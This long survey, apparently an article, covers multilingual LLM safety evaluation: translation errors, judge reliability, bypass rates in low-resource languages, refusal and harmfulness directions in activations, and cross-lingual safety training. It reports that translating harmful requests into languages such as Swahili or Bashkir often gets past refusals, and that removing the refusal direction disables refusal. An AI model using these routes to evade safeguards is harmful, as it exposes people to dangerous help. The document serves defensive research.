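Zhang and colleagues scored translations with four automatic measures and found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the prompt-specific gap. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, with a correlation of about −0.10.

Bad translations had a larger effect on individual cases. Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. They judged 4% to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 7%. Six of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. One mistranslation turned a question about hot-wiring a car into a Bengali question about warming a car, and another changed illegal drugs to medicine.

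A few such errors can distort a wider finding. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. But theft ranks that high largely because of the hot-wiring prompt, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Without those seven entries, the average τ for theft among the 100 largest gaps would fall from 4.0 to about 2.1, close to the 2.2 for discrimination.

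The 1% figure also covers only differences between prompts within the same language. If nearly all the Javanese translations were somewhat stilted, the effect would appear in γ, the difficulty of Javanese as a whole, and translation quality would still explain little of τ. The native speakers didn't rate any Javanese or Swahili prompts, although the automatic measures covered both. Cultural differences may explain some of the gaps that remain for prompts with perfect translations.

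*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the effect of translation by keeping only prompts for which two translation systems produced similar text, with an overlap score above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter changed the unsafe rate by at most 2.4 points in any language. The threshold is loose, though, and two systems can make the same mistake.

Translation errors can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe answers. A softened request may get a helpful answer that the judge marks as unsafe, while a garbled one may get no useful answer. Working with human translators, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* that poor machine translation can make a model look safer than it is.

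### Judges, harmless prompts and chance

Changing the judge can shift results by several points even when the answers stay the same. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their main judge and regraded part of the data with two others. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, the unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 28.8% to 32.7% for one Grok configuration. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's rate fell from 2.8% to 2.0%. The order of the three models didn't change, but a three-point difference between two languages or studies could easily come from the judge.

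Judges may also be less reliable in some languages than in others. Agreement among the three judges was 0.66 in Javanese and 0.78 in English, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The Frontier Model Forum describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that compared LLM judges with human experts in ten languages. The judges and experts differed most in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has a lot of text online, so judges aren't necessarily reliable even in well-resourced languages.

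Some of the prompts aren't harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one from a person who wanted to stop criminals from using their credit card. Refusing to answer that person counts as safe, just as refusing to help a thief does.

Results also vary by chance. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models were less consistent between attempts in low-resource languages. Asking each question only once therefore gives the least reliable measurements for those languages, which often also have the fewest prompts.

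Some information carries over to an untested language. When Zhang and colleagues left one language out and predicted its results from the other nine, their method scored a safe answer higher than an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when using only each model's average safety. The gain came from knowing which prompts were hard in general. τ, a prompt's gap in a particular language, added nothing because it can't be estimated without testing the prompt in that language. A small developer can use published results to choose a model and a set of difficult prompts, but not to identify which prompts fail unexpectedly in its own language.

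### Seventy-nine languages and unstable rankings

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To separate the effect of translation from a general lack of safety, Migone measured how often a model that had answered a prompt safely in English gave an unsafe answer to its translation. The average of this measure, called the bypass rate, ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

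This is consistent with the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found. A bypass rate leaves out the prompts on which a model failed in English, so it can't show that a model is less safe in English overall. A model could fail on 30% of prompts in English and 20% in Swahili and still have a substantial bypass rate, if it fails on different prompts in the two languages.

Randomness can also produce bypasses. If a model gives unsafe answers to a random 10% of prompts in every language, it will also give unsafe answers to about 10% of the translated prompts that it answered safely in English. Repeating the prompts in English would produce the same rate, so a bypass rate is most informative when compared with the rate from an English repeat.

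Migone also found that nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of applying the condition, although all three estimated the same quantity from the same answers. An invented example with two models and 100 prompts, 60 blunt and 40 subtle, shows how this can happen.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt prompts answered safely in English | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Subtle prompts answered safely in English | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
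| Unsafe answers to translated blunt prompts | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Unsafe answers to translated subtle prompts | 24 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Bypass rate, each model's own safe prompts | 30 of 100 (30%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Bypass rate, prompts safe for both models | 6 of 60 (10%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

Model A is safer than Model B on both kinds of translated prompt. But B looks better when each model is scored only on translations of the prompts it answered safely in English. B failed all the subtle prompts in English, so they are left out of its score, while those that A answered safely stay in its score and lower it. Scoring both models on the prompts that both answered safely in English puts A first again, but it leaves out the subtle prompts, where the models differ most. Readers can judge such a ranking only if the study also reports the English failure rates.

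Bypasses clustered in some language families, in a broadly similar pattern across models. But Migone found that this pattern overlapped with broken translations, so it isn't a reliable ranking of the families by risk. The differences between models in this pattern remained after every control Migone applied.

Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data (2026), which supplies language data for AI and has a commercial interest in the problem. Welo Data's earlier account of the project, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), reports high agreement between its automatic grader and human experts.

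### Which languages have tests

Better statistics can't help with languages that nobody tests. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that measure general ability. Researchers have evidently collected test data in these languages, but seldom for safety. The benchmarks largely leave out Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa.

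Most of the 37 benchmarks mix original with translated or machine-generated text, and only eight consist entirely of text by native authors. Translation without careful revision can be very poor. LinguaSafe cut the error rate in its Bengali translations from 71% to 12%, and in Malay from 36% to 3%, by having a language model adapt the text and people correct it. Another benchmark, SafetyBench, switched from ChatGPT to Baidu Translate because ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe material and altered other answers.

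Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks cover only the standard form of a language, though people also write in dialect and mix languages within a sentence. On the IndoSafety benchmark, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian. Only five of the 27 benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically.

These scores involve a good deal of judgement. Mustafa scored all the benchmarks, and Wu independently rescored 12 of them. On a scale from 0 to 2, they gave the same score 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time. They then tightened the definitions that had caused the most disagreement.

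Cost is one reason for the gaps. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding. The RTP-LX project paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its prompts into 28 languages.

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief says that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages. It recommends validating LLM judges separately in each language and reporting results by language instead of as one average. It cites the study by Zhang and colleagues as evidence of weaker safety outside English but doesn't mention the 22 configurations that did worst in English.

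According to the brief, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need to strengthen models' multilingual abilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. The brief itself proposes dividing languages into three tiers, with the fullest testing for a few high-priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. It recommends covering more languages in tests of deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose any language, including one that few of a model's ordinary users speak.

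## What happens inside the model when refusal fails

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, either it did not internally represent the request as harmful, or it did and answered anyway. The output looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the model has to learn more Amharic, which requires text that may not exist. In the second, a developer can try to strengthen the link between the model's existing representation of harm and refusal.

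Researchers can look for that signal in open-weight models, because they can read the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt.

### The harmfulness direction and score

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each activation contains 3,584 numbers. Researchers treat each activation as a point in a 3,584-dimensional space and check whether harmful and harmless prompts produce points in different parts of it.

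Aziz and colleagues took the activation h(x) at the last token of each prompt x, at one chosen layer. They averaged these activations over harmful prompts and, separately, over harmless ones. The harmfulness direction v is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (mean harmful − mean harmless) / length of (mean harmful − mean harmless)

The harmfulness score measures how far a prompt's activation lies along that direction:

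s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Harmful prompts should score higher than harmless ones.

The team computed the direction v from pooled data for ten high-resource languages and then applied it to the other 13. They used the layer where v most influenced refusal, which was layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, 20 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing v from the activations reduced refusals of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, which shows that v helps cause refusals.

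### Separable prompts with lower scores

Aziz and colleagues measured how well the score separates the two kinds of prompt using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were well above 0.5. In several cases the AUC was high even though the model refused few harmful prompts.

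However, in all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than harmful prompts in high-resource ones. The invented scores below show how this can cause refusal to fail even when harmful and harmless prompts remain perfectly separable. The model refuses any prompt that scores above the threshold.

| | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of four harmful prompts | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 6, 4, 4, 3 |
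| Scores of four harmless prompts | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Refused at threshold 5 | 4 harmful, 0 harmless | 1 harmful, 0 harmless |
| Refused at threshold 2 | 4 harmful, 1 harmless | 4 harmful, 0 harmless |

A threshold of 5 makes no errors in English but misses three of the four harmful prompts in the other language. A threshold of 2 would catch them all, but it would also make the model refuse a harmless prompt in English. The example is a simplification, because real models have no explicit threshold of this kind, but it fits another of the team's results. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations restored many refusals in low-resource languages, and these languages needed more of it than high-resource ones.

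Lower scores don't explain every failure. Aziz and colleagues used their finding to build a repair that adds the direction whenever a classifier labels a prompt as harmful, then examined the harmful prompts that each model still didn't refuse. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these prompts. It had correctly labelled 68% of them in Qwen and 50% in Llama, but the models answered those prompts even with the direction added. Amharic in Qwen was an extreme case. The classifier correctly labelled 84% of all harmful prompts, yet 52% went unrefused despite the label and the added direction. Some of those answers may have been nonsense, because the judge was told to count garbled text as a non-refusal.

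The paper's title calls these "action failures, not representation failures", but the paper concludes only that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures. The signal could still be present but weak in those cases.

### When harmless prompts resemble harmful ones

The harmless prompts in this test were ordinary instructions unrelated to the harmful ones, so a classifier could separate the two sets by topic or style without detecting harmfulness. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this possibility on Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on English prompts only and applied them to nine other languages.

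In the easy version of the test, the harmless prompts were again unrelated instructions. The hard version used XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. For example, a question about killing a computer process shares its verb with a question about killing a person. These are the AUCs for Qwen:

| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
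| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe does almost as well in Amharic as in English on the easy test, but little better than guessing in Amharic on the hard one. Aya's results were similar, with its Amharic score falling from 0.912 to 0.547.

Bad translation could produce the same pattern. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small open model, then translated them back and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal translation scores, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is good evidence that translation quality isn't the whole cause. But the check can miss some errors, because many of XSTest's safe prompts rely on English words with two meanings, and a translation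 can lose the harmless meaning while still scoring well overall.

The number of tokens per word may also matter. Qwen needed about eight tokens of Telugu for each word of the equivalent English text. When Balani and Panda accounted for both translation quality and token counts, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect. Hindi needed about as many tokens as Amharic but lost far less accuracy, so token counts can't be the full explanation either. The study covered only nine languages, which is too few to separate these causes.

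*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also used closely matched prompts, but trained a separate probe within each language. It paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless rewrite of the same structure and length, then translated both into 17 languages. Across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 in all 13 languages of the top three resource tiers, including Swahili and Hindi. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest tier, it approached 0.5 in the late layers.

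Both kinds of failure therefore seem to occur. Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful Swahili prompts, although a probe could distinguish most of them from harmless ones. In Yoruba and Zulu, the signal separating harmful from harmless prompts was nearly gone by the late layers. However, a probe trained on a single language can learn a few recurring words, so a high AUC shows that the information is available but not that the model uses it.

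### Whether languages share one refusal direction

If refusal works through the same direction in every language, English safety training should help in all of them. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported evidence for a shared direction. They created PolyRefuse, the set of translated prompts that Aziz and colleagues later extended. After discarding harmful prompts that the model showed no tendency to refuse, they computed directions in much the same way as Aziz and colleagues and called them refusal directions.

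Refusal directions were largely interchangeable among "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably. Removing the English direction sharply reduced refusals in all the languages tested, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had much the same effect. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B brought its compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

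Wang and colleagues concluded that the direction is shared but that harmful and harmless prompts are poorly separated outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own group (a) with its average distance to the nearest other group (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The score is near 1 for tight, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German, which supports their account. But Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Poor separation, at least by this measure, can't explain that difference in compliance.

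The team also found that harmful prompts the model failed to refuse lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found much the same pattern, which they describe as lower harmfulness scores. The two groups disagree mainly on whether these prompts are still far enough from the harmless ones to tell apart.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, so Ivanova repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Compliance here means the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

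| Language | Compliance | Compliance with English direction added | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Ivanova describes universality as a matter of degree. The English direction repaired refusal almost completely in Belarusian but only partly in Bashkir and Tajik. Separation was much weaker in the languages with the highest compliance, as Wang and colleagues would predict.

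Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik transferred poorly. Ivanova concludes that they don't reliably affect refusal in any language, which seems too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, so it must contain part of the refusal signal in those languages.

The result also depended on the layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova measured the directions, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, so the two had almost nothing in common. The similarity was greatest at about layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. A study of a single layer could therefore miss a signal in other layers. These results come from one model, and no native speaker checked the translations.

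### How much of the English signal remains in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic measurements. To build its dataset, LoDNA, native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and wrote a second version of each prompt to fit local culture.

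For each language, they subtracted the mean activation of safe prompts from the mean activation of harmful ones. They then calculated how much of the English difference reappeared in the other language:

retained signal = (English difference · other difference) / (English difference · English difference) × 100%

At 100%, harmful prompts in the other language would stand as far from safe ones, along the English direction, as they do in English. These are the results for the literal translations at layer 16:

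| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and six are negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average. The only large value is for Swahili in Llama. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

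Harmful and harmless prompts can be easy to separate even when the retained signal is small, because the retained signal measures only the distance between the two groups' means, while the AUC also reflects the spread around them. Suppose the means are 10 units apart in English and 0.8 apart in Twi, so Twi retains 8% of the signal. The Twi prompts are still easy to tell apart if they typically vary by 0.2 units around their mean, but they overlap almost completely if they vary by 3 units. The negative values are harder to reconcile with a high AUC, since they mean the two groups are in the wrong order.

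Oppong and colleagues argue that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't route them to refusal. Their main evidence is that the difference between harmful and safe prompts pointed in almost the same direction whether the harmful prompts were literal or culturally adapted, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 out of 1. This is weak evidence because both calculations subtract the same safe prompts. Anything that sets those prompts apart from the harmful ones, such as length or format, would make the two results look alike. A fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request is better evidence, since the model clearly processed the request well enough to fulfil it.

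The study is also correlational. The models split Amharic into many fragments and sometimes produced corrupted script, which may have distorted the activations before any safety signal could form.

### The semantic bottleneck

Differences between layers may account for some of the disagreement. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) translated the same requests into several languages and used two silhouette scores to measure how the activations grouped at each layer. One score grouped the activations by language, and the other grouped them by meaning, with all translations of a request in the same group.

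In early layers, activations clustered mainly by language. In the middle layers, activations for translations of the same request clustered together, and near the output, where the model generates text in one language, they separated by language again. The semantic bottleneck, as Yang and colleagues call it, is the layer where clustering by meaning most outweighs clustering by language. Across seven models it lay between 44% and 68% of the way through the network, such as layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Its position hardly changed when they used other translation tools.

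Around this layer, harmful prompts in English and Swahili also clustered together, apart from the harmless ones. The team therefore trained a small classifier on bottleneck activations from English, Chinese and Korean prompts and tested how well it recognised harm in other languages. They compared its accuracy with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in the same language. The results followed a curve that rises quickly and then flattens:

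harm recognition = c · (1 − a · e^(−b · MMLU accuracy))

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of 3.5, 8 and 0.95, harm recognition would be 50% at an MMLU score of 25%, which is what guessing achieves. It would rise to 81% at an MMLU score of 40% and 91% at 55%. The first 15-point gain in MMLU would therefore add 31 points of harm recognition, while the next would add only 10.

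For Swahili in the Qwen2.5 models, the curve explained 98.8% of the variation. For Thai and the Qwen3 models, the figure averaged about 90%. The paper lists only six Qwen2.5 models and the curve has three adjustable constants, so a close fit is easier to get. Larger models also tend to be better at many things, so the correlation doesn't show that general competence causes harm recognition. If it does, which is plausible, a model that can barely read a language has little harm signal for any cheap method to use.

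Yang and colleagues based a training method on the bottleneck. Even without that method, the layer pattern suggests that a harm signal learned in English should transfer best in the middle of the network and worse near the output.

### How far the results conflict

Swahili in Qwen2.5 appears in four of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Signal learned from | Harmless prompts | Result for Swahili |
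|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Ten high-resource languages | Unrelated instructions | AUC well above 0.5 |
| Balani and Panda, easy test | English | Unrelated instructions | AUC 0.991 |
| Balani and Panda, hard test | English | Similar wording | AUC 0.786 |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Swahili | Rewritten harmful prompts | AUC at least 0.85 |
| Oppong and colleagues | English | Safe prompts | Retained signal −1.1% |

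Most of these results are compatible. Activations for Swahili prompts contain information about harm, which a probe trained on Swahili can detect fairly well. A probe trained on English can detect it too, but less reliably when the wording alone doesn't show whether a prompt is harmful. Ifebi and colleagues also found that the harm-related directions of the lowest-resource languages were almost at right angles to the English ones, which fits the small retained signals in the LoDNA study.

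The negative value for Swahili conflicts with the AUCs. The studies used different prompts, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages instead of using English alone, but nobody has tested which difference is responsible. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the conflict, since Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 in Qwen2.5 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16.

The choice of layer could matter more for the hard test. Balani and Panda chose the layer where their probe worked best in English, which for Qwen2.5-7B was layer 23. Yang and colleagues found the same model's bottleneck at layer 19, and layer 23 is in the region where activations begin to separate by language again. English-trained probes might do better in Swahili or Amharic at layer 19. The choice of layer can't explain Ivanova's weak separation in Bashkir and Tajik, though, because layer 30 of Qwen2.5-14B is only one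 layer past that model's bottleneck.

The studies also use the terms "harmfulness direction" and "refusal direction" for similar calculations, but harmfulness and refusal may be separate signals. According to Balani and Panda, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can internally represent a prompt as harmless and still refuse it, or represent it as harmful and still comply. A direction chosen for its effect on refusal is likely to mix the two signals, so we can't tell from a weak result which one is missing.

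The evidence supports different diagnoses for different languages. In Swahili, the models tested usually represent harm internally but often fail to refuse. Amharic is uncertain, because its high AUCs come from tests with unrelated harmless prompts and nearly vanish when the harmful and harmless prompts are worded similarly. In Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, the harm signal is weak or hard to find with an English direction, though adding that direction still prevented about half of the failures in Bashkir and Tajik. None of these studies covers Somali, but small models could barely write it in Dahir's test, and the competence curve suggests that their harm signal would be weak.

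A developer with an open-weight model can run the same check before choosing a remedy. The check requires harmful prompts in the target language, harmless prompts with similar wording, and a speaker who can confirm that the translation preserved the difference between them.

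## Training on English and a few large languages

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests in Slovenian or Swahili can start by training it on English safety data, which already exists and is often free. This requires no translators or annotators, but it works only if the model also applies the refusals it learns in English to the other language.

### English training against toxic text

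Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported an encouraging early result in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained several open models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models the openings of toxic passages in 17 languages and scored the models' continuations with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier.

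The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues think the larger models improved less because of the training method. They updated every weight in the smallest models but used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also compresses the original weights, for the rest. QLoRA training updated less than 2% of the parameters and took about a day for most of these models.

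The researchers found 36 neurons in mGPT, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words, often in several languages at once. Turning these neurons down manually, without any training, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO also reduced the neurons' activity in every language, which helps explain how training on English pairs could change Spanish or Russian text.

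A model can avoid toxic text by making certain words less likely, but to refuse a request for help with fraud, it has to recognise what the request is for, because the harmful answer may contain no offensive words. Li and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found little transfer for refusals, and tested only high- and mid-resource languages themselves because Perspective API didn't cover the others.

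### RefusEU's four training mixes

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested refusal directly. They took versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that no longer refused and trained them with DPO on four mixes of RefusEU pairs. Each language in a mix contributes 2,889 pairs, and the test set has 1,400 other harmful prompts per language. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table shows average attack success rates.

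| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All 12 (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |
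| Meta's original chat model | – | 2.02% | 18.49% | 1.61% | 4.42% |

Training on English pairs alone made the 8B model much safer in the lower-resource languages than Meta's chat version. After the same training, the 70B model gave harmful answers about twice as often as Meta's version. It did so for 19.8% of harmful prompts in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Balanced training reduced its average rate of harmful answers in the lower-resource languages to below 1%.

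Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced training gave the lowest attack success rate at both model sizes, but their table contradicts this for the 8B model. At that size, the balanced mix had the highest overall rate of the four mixes, at 3.5%, compared with 2.1% for the mix without English and 2.5% for English alone. The table is more reliable than the text because its averages match the results for individual languages. English-only training also did better than the balanced mix at 8B on RTP-LX, a separate toxicity benchmark, with 1.0% against 2.2%.

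The balanced mix has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so its advantage at 70B could come from more training as well as from more languages. A fairer test would spread 2,889 pairs over all 12 languages. Still, the results suggest that the choice of languages matters. Training on six times as many pairs as the English mix, all in high-resource languages, cut the 70B model's rate in the lower-resource languages only from 9.1% to 5.2%. Doubling that data by adding the lower-resource languages cut the rate to 0.8%.

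A low attack success rate also doesn't mean that users could read the refusals. After English-only training, the 8B model answered in the user's language only about half the time in the lower-resource languages, and 23% of the time in Slovak, while the 70B model almost always did. The 8B model may therefore have done well partly by switching to English, where it had learned to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B similarly wrote almost all its refusals in English, and its attack success rate stayed below 2% in all 12 languages.

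Switching languages doesn't prevent harmful answers on its own, though. In a separate run, Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model only on Lithuanian pairs. It then answered Polish prompts in Polish only 5% of the time, but still gave harmful answers to 20% of the prompts.

The 8B model also became less useful. On ordinary writing tasks in the lower-resource languages, an LLM judge gave it an average of 1.1 out of 5 for correctness after English-only training and 1.7 after balanced training, compared with 2.7 for Meta's chat version. These scores are approximate, because some values are identical in the paper's fluency and correctness tables, which suggests a copying error. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test changed by less than one percentage point, so the model probably hadn't lost much knowledge. It may have answered in the wrong language or refused harmless tasks. Every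 RefusEU pair rewards a refusal, and the study didn't measure over-refusal.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also tried translating each task into English and the answer back. In the lower-resource languages, this gave better answers than having the 8B models respond directly. It might also help with safety, because the model would receive harmful requests in English, but they tested only answer quality.

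### Swahili after English, Chinese and Korean training

All the RefusEU languages are European and use the Latin alphabet. Yang and colleagues tested transfer between less similar languages. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on safety data in English, Chinese and Korean, then tested them in all ten MultiJail languages. The table shows the success rates of attacks on Qwen in five of them. KTO, ORPO and CPO are alternatives to DPO. KTO, for example, learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

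| Training method | English | Thai | Javanese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% | 8% | 27% | 56% |
| SFT | 0% | 0% | 8% | 13% | 51% |
| DPO | 2% | 2% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| KTO | 0% | 1% | 5% | 11% | 57% |
| ORPO | 0% | 1% | 2% | 12% | 45% |
| CPO | 2% | 2% | 6% | 19% | 44% |

Every method reduced the rate of harmful answers in Bengali, which was not in the training data, from 27% to between 11% and 19%. In Swahili, the model still gave harmful answers to about half the prompts with every method. On translated HarmBench prompts, the Swahili rate fell from 86% to between 56% and 79%.

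On MultiJail, Llama improved more in Swahili, from 46% to between 19% and 38%. Nearly all the results are whole percentages, which suggests that each language was tested with about 100 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

GPT-4o judged the answers. When Yang and colleagues checked 200 of its labels by hand, 96.5% were correct overall, but only 80% were correct in Swahili. A 20% error rate is too small to explain why Qwen failed on half of the prompts, but it makes the ranking of the methods in Swahili unreliable.

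### MPO and the English reward gap

Several newer training methods use the model's English behaviour as a guide for other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO* (multilingual reward gap optimization), start by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in each language:

gap = log π(safe | prompt) / n_safe − log π(unsafe | prompt) / n_unsafe

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and n is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually shorter than harmful answers, and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. The gap was much larger in English than in other languages, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 translated prompts show:

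| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Attack success rate | 9% | 15% | 22% | 50% | 57% | 55% |

A gap of 1.58 means that the model assigns the tokens of the safe answer, on average, about 4.9 times the probability of those of the unsafe one (e^1.58). In Swahili the ratio is about 1.05, so the tokens of the two answers are, on average, almost equally probable.

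MPO trains the model to bring the gap in the other language up to the English one:

loss = (β · gap_target − gap_English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so it stays fixed during training. The scaling factor β is 1 or 1.5. The second term penalises changes to how the model processes English, where h is the model's activation at the last token of an English prompt and h₀ is the original model's activation for the same prompt.

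Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 1 and a pair has a gap of 1.6 in English and 0.1 in Swahili. The first term is then (0.1 − 1.6)² = 2.25. It falls to 0.16 if training raises the Swahili gap to 1.2, reaches zero at 1.6, and rises to 0.16 again at 2.0. MPO therefore penalises the model for overshooting the English gap, whereas DPO would keep rewarding a wider gap, though by less and less.

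MPO needs a small number of preference pairs in every target language. For each of 100 harmful English prompts, the team paired the model's own refusal with an unsafe answer from an existing dataset. They then used Google Translate to translate everything into six languages, for a total of 700 pairs including the English originals. Training used eight A100 graphics processors.

On MultiJail, the success rate of Swahili attacks on Llama fell from 37.8% to 10.8%. DPO on the same 700 pairs left it at 37.1%, and ORPO, the best of the other methods in Swahili, lowered it to 21.3%. General ability stayed about the same. For Gemma-2-9B, the Swahili rate fell from 14.6% to 7.9%.

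Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate in Swahili fell only from 98.1% to 92.4%. Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as failures, and they attribute the poor result to the model's weak Swahili, which often made its answers irrelevant. Yang and colleagues measured 56% for the same model on the same benchmark, so irrelevant answers probably account for much of the 98.1%. Training a model to prefer translated refusals can't help much if it can barely write the language.

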